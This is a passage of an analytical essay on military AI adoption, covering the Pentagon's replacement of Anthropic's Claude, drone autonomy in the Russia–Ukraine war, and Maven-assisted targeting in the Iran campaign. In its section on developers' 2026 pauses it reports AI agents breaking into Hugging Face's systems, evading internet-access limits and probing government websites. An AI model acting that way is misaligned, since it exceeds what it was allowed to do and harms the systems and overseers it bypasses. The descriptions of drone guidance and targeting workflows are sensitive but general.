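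Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's limits, because the Pentagon could still replace the company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and nobody in the case disputes this. The courts disagree about whether the government may punish a supplier that refuses.

### How a buyer gets around a refusal

A supplier's refusal stops a particular use only if the buyer cannot get a good enough substitute elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 50% chance of refusing and decides independently. A buyer with one possible supplier is refused half the time. With four suppliers, all refuse about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and with eight, about 0.4%. Adding suppliers makes any one company's refusal less likely to stop the use, even if each company remains just as likely to refuse.

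Sullivan notes that in 2025 the Pentagon already had parallel contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. He reads this as a rich state's willingness to waste money on competing products, but the contracts also made it easier for the Pentagon to manage if any one company refused.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The Breaking Defense article they cite counts seven firms, which would make eight with Anthropic. But the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, which suggests eight newcomers. The exact number is unsettled, though the Pentagon has plenty of alternatives to Anthropic either way.

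Real companies do not decide independently, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gave the others a reason to agree to its terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar punishment without warning. Employees of OpenAI and Google put some pressure in the other direction by filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So far, the leading developers have not all refused the same use. If they did, the Pentagon would have to accept a weaker model, build its own or compel one of them.

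OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticising a direct competitor, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted. If the Pentagon has followed Hegseth's strategy, the newer contracts all allow any lawful use.

A company could accept that clause and still train its model to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this riskier, because the majority counted restrictions built into Claude as a reason to exclude it. Anthropic argues in its petition that, under the majority's reading, the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic may be exaggerating, but developers generally train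 their models to refuse some requests, so others could also face exclusion.

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, makes replacement a standing policy. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, such as its ban on suppliers being able to disable an AI system. Agencies can end a contract for default, if the company has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no failure.

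Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) takes the clause to cover any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. That reading is broader than the quoted words. A company that openly rejects a term during negotiations has not obviously shown a repeated pattern of conduct, and a written limit that it cannot enforce does not let it disable anything. But agencies will apply the clause first and courts will review it later, if at all, so a cautious supplier may act as if the broad reading is correct.

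Replacing a supplier quickly can also weaken testing. According to Lin's order, cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations on each new Claude model before they approve it for operations. Every replacement needs similar testing. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match its longer list of vendors. It must therefore either delay using new models or check them less thoroughly.

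### Developers' pauses in 2026

Anthropic's limits covered how a customer used a finished model. A developer can also refuse to build or release the next one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2026, despite the rivalry with China.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal,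 reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of the argument from competition, that nobody can risk stopping while China keeps going. But they don't refute it, since some lasted only weeks and a company may pause to protect its reputation or avoid liability. There seems to be no public evidence that the Pentagon asked either company to shorten or abandon a pause.

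National security concerns may even have given AI companies reasons to stop. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites, and the June export controls had already led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A government that wants AI for its own forces also has reasons to keep it from other countries' forces and to keep developers' agents off government networks.

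Competition weakened one AI company's promise to pause development. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer stop if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The change took effect on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but there seems to be no evidence that it was connected to the meeting. The competitor could just as easily be OpenAI as a Chinese lab, so the change is better evidence of commercial pressure than of military demand.

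### What the limits changed

Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than seven months. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It missed its original end-of-August deadline, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that classified work was about to move. The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

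For most of that time the armed forces kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing BBC interviews with people familiar with the matter, reports that Pentagon staff used it for research, analysis and intelligence until late September. Removing it was slow partly because it was built into Maven, the department's main platform for sorting intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools can be hard to remove once they are integrated.

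This dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not enough to keep its terms. It protected the company's place in existing systems for a few months but gave it little influence over new ones. While Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon turned to rival models for the site.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the dispute made them seem. They allowed analysts to use Claude to help identify targets, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. An executive once questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. There is no publicly known case of the two prohibitions stopping something the armed forces were about to do.

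Based on this record, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the Pentagon with AI. The Pentagon's move away from Claude was delayed more than its use of AI was. The refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work, but Anthropic feared it could lose billions of dollars in revenue as a result. There is no public information on whether the Pentagon now uses another company's model for that work.

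## Drones and targeting software in the Russia–Ukraine war

The AI on drones in Ukraine is far simpler than Claude, which Anthropic kept out of autonomous weapons. A typical program runs on a cheap chip, tracks a truck or a trench in a video image, and keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight. Small Ukrainian companies build these programs, often from open-source code, so no single supplier can block the technology.

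The war is the best evidence that armed forces adopt AI early. The number of drones rose sharply after 2022. AI spread later, and drones that choose and attack targets by themselves are still rare. Accounts of the war often fail to distinguish the number of drones from the share that carry AI and the share that can act without a pilot.

### The number of drones

Most of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Production figures come mainly from Ukrainian officials and the industry. The Australian Army Research Centre gives the output of Ukrainian companies for 2022 and 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* bases its 2024 figure on a statement by Rustem Umerov, then the defence minister. The figures for 2026 are forecasts. President Volodymyr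 Zelensky made one in June, which Kostenko (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site DSnews. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, gave another in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | Seven companies' output (Australian Army Research Centre) |
| 2024 | about 2 million, including over 1.5 million FPV drones | Minister's statement and industry data (CSIS) |
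| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones | Output of more than 500 companies (Australian Army Research Centre) |
| 2026 | about 10 million | President's forecast (Kostenko) |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones | Serviceman's forecast (UA.News) |

The figure of 10 million drones was Ukraine's annual production capacity in KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) and Zelensky's forecast in June 2026. By July he was saying that Ukraine already made 10 million a year and was aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). The Hoover Institution puts Ukraine's use in 2026 at 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year, so either many drones were in storage or one of the figures is wrong.

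In October, Ukraine's defence ministry said its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

Ukraine keeps a better record of hits than of production. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video. The 2026 total passed two million by 17 November, according to UA.News' *the defense forces have struck more than 2 million enemy targets* (2026). Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January to about 257,300 in October. Units enter each hit in Delta, the armed forces' battlefield information system, and specialists from Brave1, a state technology agency, check it. Video makes hits harder to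 invent, but the government is still checking its own claims, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target.

### The share that carry AI

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it made that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, cautioned that the true total might be much higher. She also estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That 50% is an outsider's estimate of a goal, though people sometimes quote it as if Ukraine had achieved it.

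The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. That conclusion is now out of date. A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that AI guidance had spread widely on FPV drones from 2025, and then in 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that hit supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. There seems to be no public count of how many drones carry AI guidance.

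Fibre-optic drones trail a long cable that carries the pilot's signal, so the enemy has no radio link to jam and the drone has much less need of AI to finish its flight. By September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). If few of these fibre-optic drones carry AI, then no more than about 30% of all the Guard's drones do. Other forces may use a different mix.

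### The share that can act without a pilot

Early in 2025, CSIS found no truly autonomous systems on the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukraine had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Those missions include carrying supplies and evacuating people, and the totals don't show how much each robot did by itself.

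Some of Ukraine's long-range drones are only partly autonomous. A route into Russia may have more than 1,000 waypoints, and some drones navigate without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored maps and images. Yet the Lyutyi, one of the most successful models, relied mainly on a person for the final approach in early 2025. With an FPV drone that has terminal guidance, by contrast, the pilot flies most of the way and the software takes over at the end.

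The drones most likely to have been truly autonomous in 2025 were Russian. In May, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that could select and strike a target without an operator's approval. Ukraine tested a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and can reportedly find targets itself. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian forces have also flown more than a hundred missions with software from the company Swarmer that chooses which drone in a group strikes first. These numbers are small compared with the 9,000 drones Ukraine uses each day.

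In September 2026, an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* did not expect human operators to disappear even in the medium term. He worried that a drone flying 200 km alone might make an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. A month later, Zelensky warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

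### From a front-line problem to a revised drone

Ukraine's forces adopt most new drone technology through a loop that begins with a problem at the front. For example, when Russian jammers cut the link between pilots and their drones, a small company might write software that can finish the flight without the link. It puts the software on a module about the size of a bar of soap, which fits many kinds of drone. The armed forces register the module as a separate product, so a manufacturer can add it to an existing drone without designing a new one.

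Buying can start with a single military unit, which uses a module in combat, records what happens and tells the company what went wrong. The company then revises the software and sends out a new version, and the ministry can order in bulk once the module works. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that some people call the conflict a "crowdfunding war" because new ways of buying and developing technology made the drone revolution possible.

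Some steps of this loop take days and others take years:

- Soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.
- Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new weapon's sound. Its developers then update every sensor remotely.
- The company ZIR takes between several weeks and a month to fit its guidance module to a new model of drone.
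- Russia's Tyuvik attack drone took about eleven months to go from its first presentation to serial production.
- The American company Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while it developed a drone that could resist Russian jamming.

AI guidance was one of the slower parts of drone development, taking roughly two years to go from early work to wide use. Both sides had begun to focus on it by mid-2023, and Ukraine showed drones equipped with it in March 2024, but one Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. Developers can revise a working system very quickly, but they are slower when they have to solve a hard engineering problem first.

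Armed forces also had to reorganise to use drones well, as factories once did to use electricity. Ukrainian brigades formed their first drone assault companies at the beginning of 2023, and a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, followed in June 2024, according to OSW (2025). In February 2025, another scheme combined the five most effective drone assault units to create a "kill zone" 10–15 km deep along the front. Two years is very fast for such a change, though the army did not have to give up its older branches to make it.

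### Brave1 and the points system

Brave1, a government agency, connects more than 1,500 military start-ups with front-line units and buyers, according to CEPA's *Ukraine and the Future of War*. Ukraine's defence industry has grown from about 300 companies in 2022 to nearly 1,000, most of them private. A company with a poor product can therefore fail without ending the whole programme.

Through its "Test in Ukraine" scheme, Brave1 also lets foreign companies try their weapons in the war. The companies get performance data and comments from soldiers that would otherwise take years of simulated tests. Sullivan reports that Brave1's head advertises "no need to wait months for testing permits". Sullivan attributes the speed directly to the missing safeguards, but it also depends on having a real enemy to test against and users who can explain a failure the same day, which ending permits in a peaceful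 country would not provide.

Ukraine still formally approves new weapons. In the first eight months of 2026, the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment, or about six a day. Nearly 91% came from Ukrainian manufacturers. At that rate, the ministry can hardly evaluate each model as thoroughly as a fighter aircraft, but an FPV drone that fails usually costs much less.

Under the points system, units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment. A unit that fights well gets more drones, and it can choose the ones that worked without waiting for a general staff to write requirements. But the system may also lead a crew to choose a target that scores well on video over one that matters more to the battle, and it gives the crew a reason to claim as many hits as possible. The checks that make the hit count fairly credible are therefore also needed to stop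 units from earning points by exaggerating.

### Why jamming created a market for terminal guidance

A jammer broadcasts a powerful signal on the frequencies that a drone uses, drowning out the pilot's commands or satellite navigation. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, and use larger systems to disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers sometimes bring down its own drones. Even without jamming, a hill or building can block the pilot's signal as a drone descends.

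Pilots may also see and respond to events two or three seconds late. A truck travelling at 64 km/h covers about 36–53 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the truck on the screen may be aiming at a spot it has already left.

Terminal guidance deals with all these problems by having software take over from the pilot before the drone reaches the jammed area. In a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline. If the drone locks on from 500 metres away and the jammer reaches 300 metres, losing the signal no longer matters much.

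In this version, a human still chooses the target and the software tracks it. Automatic target recognition goes further, with software scanning the video and identifying possible targets itself. Some Ukrainian modules do both, but software that can track a target cannot necessarily distinguish a military vehicle from a bus.

Onboard software also makes a drone less dependent on its communications provider. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a SpaceX satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian units that hunt Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Ukraine had no quick substitute for it.

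### What the guidance adds

The most quoted figures come from Bondar's interviews for CSIS, in which people from several military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures did not come from a controlled trial, and the companies sell the product. Crews may also save the drones with autonomous navigation for larger targets or clearer weather, which could account for some of the difference.

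CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators said that most missions with cheap FPV drones had a success rate of 10–15%, while highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%. For those pilots, a 75% hit rate would be 1.5 to 2.5 times their usual rate. AI therefore helps an army most when it is short of experienced pilots.

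Manufacturers give different accounts of how well targeting software works. ZIR says that its module locks on from 1 km away and can hit vehicles moving at 64 km/h, with a precision of about 90 cm. But the manufacturer who called the technology raw in May 2025 told Ukrainian journalists that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the software struggled with moving ones. Developers also warned that performance varied with weather, visibility and interference, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. Even with a successful lock, the drone often reaches the tank but misses the weak point where a strike would destroy it.

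Ukraine had good reason to buy the modules even if these figures are exaggerated. The Fourth Law's module costs $50–100, less than 10% of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relies on the company's account. If the module makes a drone 10% more expensive, it pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15% to 16.5%. A tenth of the gain the manufacturer promises would more than cover the cost.

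The count of confirmed hits gives a rough check on how widely AI guidance was used. If half of the 4.5 million FPV drones made in 2025 had carried it and hit 75% of the time, and the rest had hit 15% of the time, there would have been about two million hits. Ukraine confirmed about 820,000, including some by bomber drones. Many FPV drones were probably still in storage, and some hits left no usable video. But the gap is large enough to suggest that well under half of the drones had AI guidance, or that it worked less well than the interviewees claimed.

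### Delta and the use of combat data

Delta gathers information from drones, satellites, cameras and other sensors and puts enemy positions on a digital map. Almost every unit commander and many ordinary soldiers can open the map on a phone or tablet. CSIS says Ukraine's sources produce tens of terabytes of data a day, far more than people could examine.

Vezha, a video system connected to Delta, uses AI to rank live drone footage by how much is happening, so that analysts watch the most active feeds first. It uses models from the defence ministry's Avengers team to spot vehicles, and it can pass targets to strike units through the map. This makes it targeting software, though in early 2025 people still did most of the classifying and recording of what the footage showed.

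Other tools feed different kinds of evidence into Delta. Zvook's sensors cost about $500 each, and a detection usually appears on the map within 12 seconds. Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and searches thousands of chat messages for useful reports. Its founder estimates that it cuts human labour by 99%, but this figure does not measure how often Griselda misinterprets a conversation.

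By October 2026 Ukraine was moving from software that finds targets to software that makes predictions. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a model developed with NATO was ready to be integrated into the army's software. The model uses past attacks and weather data to forecast which drones Russia will use, where and when. A second tool, which ranks plans for artillery, was still in trials.

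The Avengers team's history shows how quickly military AI can go out of date. In 2022 the team trained models on footage from roadside cameras to follow Russian convoys. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine, the convoys disappeared and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which the same tank might appear from a new angle or as a few blurred pixels.

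Volunteers and companies helped label the new footage under common rules. The team kept a separate set of test images, including some of tanks that were camouflaged or behind anti-drone nets, so that a model could not do well just by memorizing its training images. Several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. They also run on cheaper chips, which is one reason success with drones is weak evidence about frontier models.

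Ukraine now uses its battlefield data to attract allies. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, offered partners access to millions of labelled combat images for training AI, according to Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026). Approved developers can train a model in a protected system without removing sensitive footage from it. The partners improve their products, and Ukraine gets to test them. Britain has since signed a deal to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

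### Russia's parallel adoption

Russia was using machine vision on its Lancet-3 drones in 2023, before Ukraine had an equivalent. The early results were poor. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russian developers were also working on fibre-optic drones, which from mid-2024 gave Russian troops an advantage that Ukraine had to race to match.

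The Institute for the Study of War thought in 2025 that Moscow's efforts to control volunteer groups and centralise drone production might hold back AI. By April 2026, Russia seemed to be adopting AI well enough. It took available AI tools, tested them in combat and spread the ones that worked, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026). Drone schools taught soldiers to use new tools faster than formal military institutions did.

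Russia also relies heavily on foreign civilian technology. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 components useful for AI, such as processors and memory, recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. More than half came from companies based in the United States, and fewer than 9% from Chinese companies. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep from a determined buyer.

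Late in 2026, Russia was sending AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Lee said that automatic target recognition still made many errors, but that Russia wanted to add AI to more drones and cruise missiles in 2027. The errors mostly endanger people in Ukrainian cities, which closely fits Sullivan's argument about harms to outsiders.

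Jet engines may have been a more important improvement for Russia than AI. In the last full week of November 2026, nearly 60% of Russia's long-range drones had them. Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet drones, compared with 91% of the slower attack drones and decoys, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The jet drones were therefore about two and a half times as likely to get through. Russia bought whatever solved the problem, and AI had to compete with simpler solutions such as jet engines and fibre-optic cable.

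### Have drones changed the war?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier wars. Attacks failed with heavy losses against deep, well-prepared defences and succeeded against thin ones, as they had in the world wars. Soldiers adapted to new weapons by spreading out and hiding, so how armies fought still mattered more than their equipment. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues had studied earlier wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones remained vulnerable to air defence and jamming, and that the old contest between hiding and finding would continue.

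Later sceptics have added evidence from Ukraine. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* reports that a Royal United Services Institute study found that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. It also argues that drones have not let either side break through and keep advancing. An August 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, concludes that small drones have not affected strategic outcomes and warns the Pentagon against "AI-hype".

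Drones may also look strong because the other forces in the war are weak. Justin Bronk writes in Foreign Affairs that neither side controls the air, and that neither has been able to mount large attacks combining tanks, infantry and aircraft since mid-2023. Cheap drones do well against small groups of infantry crossing minefields. An article in War on the Rocks compares drones to medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated only because the infantry of the time was bad.

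Drones made about four in five of Ukraine's successful strikes in 2025. By September 2026, Fedorov put their share at over 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Firsov says Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people but now often have only a few. Drones also cut supply roads. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in July 2025 Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that soldiers had to carry supplies on foot.

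The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that these trends together meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. Its answer to Bronk is the trouble that Iran's drones have recently caused American and Gulf forces, which fight under very different conditions from those in Ukraine. Kasapoğlu goes further and describes a war "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that pilots still choose most targets.

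Biddle's view of the outcome has held up better than Calcara's doubts about the weapon. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia lost 120–160 soldiers for every square mile it took in 2025, and that rate doubled in early 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Military Offers Lessons Learned to NATO* (2026). But Russia kept attacking, and Ukraine's General Staff counted 205 battles in one day that November. Drones have greatly increased the attacker's losses but have not ended the slow war of attrition.

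Two armies can both adopt new technology quickly and still be stuck in a stalemate. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* draws on the Red Queen effect, in which competitors must keep improving just to keep their places. When one side jams drones, the other turns to drones guided by cable or AI, so both sides adopt new technology quickly and neither gets far ahead. The sceptics may therefore be right that drones have not transformed the war, but this does not weaken the claim that war speeds up adoption, because an army will buy a drone that helps it hold a village even if drones do not transform warfare.

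### What the case shows about states at peace

Russia was already using dangerous weapons against Ukraine, so Ukraine did not have to estimate the chance that a rival would field them. In the threshold example, the probability p was close to 100% and the loss L was the possible loss of the country. Ukraine was also short of soldiers, so a machine that could replace one was worth buying even if it often failed. A state at peace has less to lose by waiting a year and more time to find out what works.

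Russia seized Crimea and sent forces into the Donbas in 2014, and private Ukrainian companies began making reconnaissance drones afterwards. Yet after eight years of limited war with a much stronger neighbour, Ukraine made only about 5,000 drones in 2022. Less advanced drone parts and software explain some of the delay, but fear of a rival was clearly not enough by itself to bring about the later expansion.

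Ukraine also had fewer expensive weapons programmes to protect. The KSE Institute says American procurement is built for complex programmes with long cycles, while Ukraine's forces could put money into cheap drones without cancelling much else. In March 2026 the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations, and Carnegie finds the same attitude in some Western armed forces that prefer costly equipment. Skydio had built its older drone to peacetime American military specifications from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and Russian jammers defeated it in 2022.

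Russia had a large established arms industry and still adopted AI drones, which suggests that being at war mattered more than having few old programmes to protect. The evidence is limited because it covers only two countries in the same war, and because many of Russia's innovations came from volunteers outside the arms industry.

The low price of an FPV drone also limits what other armed forces can learn from Ukraine's experience. When a guidance module fails, the usual loss is a cheap aircraft and a missed target, and the crew can try again within minutes. Ukraine's engineers learned what to fix from thousands of such failures. An army can't learn the same way with an expensive aircraft or a system that warns of nuclear attack, and a country at peace has no daily combat to learn from.

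States at peace can save part of the development work by buying Ukrainian drones or training their software on Ukrainian data, but they still have to decide how many drones to buy. The Pentagon's latest reported order from one Ukrainian company was for 1,320 FPV drones, which Ukraine's forces would use up in about three and a half hours.

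## AI targeting software in the Gaza and Iran campaigns

Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026 are the best-known cases of armed forces using AI to propose targets from a distance. A headquarters that approves the wrong building can kill everyone inside, which is more harm than a drone that misses in Ukraine usually does. Officially, both campaigns kept a person in charge of every decision, so preventing such mistakes depended largely on how much that person could still check.

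### From sensor data to an order to strike

The best-documented targeting software is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its screens and tools, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the staff work around them.

1. Maven puts the image on a digital map together with drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
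2. A computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the lorry, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label.
3. Intelligence staff check the lorry against military databases and decide whether to list it as a possible target. They also keep "no-strike" lists of places such as schools.
4. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a specialist picks the weapon.
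5. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike.
6. A person selects the target and orders the strike, which Maven allows from the same screen. Staff then use new footage to assess the damage.

Computer vision may play no part in selecting a building as a target. Because a building doesn't move, staff may have listed it years earlier.

Accounts differ on Claude's role in targeting. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports. Defense One calls it an add-on, since Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than language models. But according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, two sources told the Washington Post that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. These accounts are compatible, because an older database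 could have supplied the coordinates while Claude helped sort the targets.

The Pentagon has also credited Grok, xAI's model, with helping in 2,000 of the strikes, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The official who made the claim was arguing that Grok must run without interruption, so he had a reason to stress its importance.

### Nine years of Maven

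The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

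Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, and the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

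All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon is extending it to supplies, force readiness and budgeting.

Maven took almost seven years to go from its founding to the first strikes that the military publicly credited to it, while Claude went from Palantir's announcement to use in a major war in about 15 months. Claude's path was probably shorter because Maven already had users, data connections and a place in the staff's routine, so Palantir could add a new model without anyone reorganising a headquarters. The military had largely completed Narayanan and Kapoor's slow stage, in which an organisation rebuilds its work around a technology, before Claude arrived.

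### What the strike totals measure

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. The figure comes from a Washington Post report relayed in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some accounts call these 13,000 strikes, although a single target can be struck several times.

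The number of targets struck on the first day is a poor measure of how fast AI finds targets. Officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Maven may have suggested many of the added locations, but much of the target list could have existed without it. The number struck also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in place.

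CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Project Maven. That is difficult to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which took place 14 years before Maven existed. Experts told RTÉ that the first day in Iran was roughly twice the scale of the American "Shock and Awe" assault in that invasion.

The reduction in staff may matter more than the number of strikes. In exercises in 2023–24, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. The exercises put no real civilians at risk of being misidentified, and the comparison measures output rather than mistakes. But even a much smaller reduction in staff would let an army run many more targeting cells.

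Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300–500 targets a day. By then the staff had presumably used up much of the prepared list, so this pace is better evidence of what they could sustain with Maven. It is also far below the programme's latest speed of 5,000 targets a day, a figure Kane and Chaudhry cite from the book *Project Maven*, but proposing a target takes fewer resources than bombing it. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the war had shown that planners needed a better picture of their munitions stocks over 90 days, which suggests that they worried about running out of weapons as well as targets.

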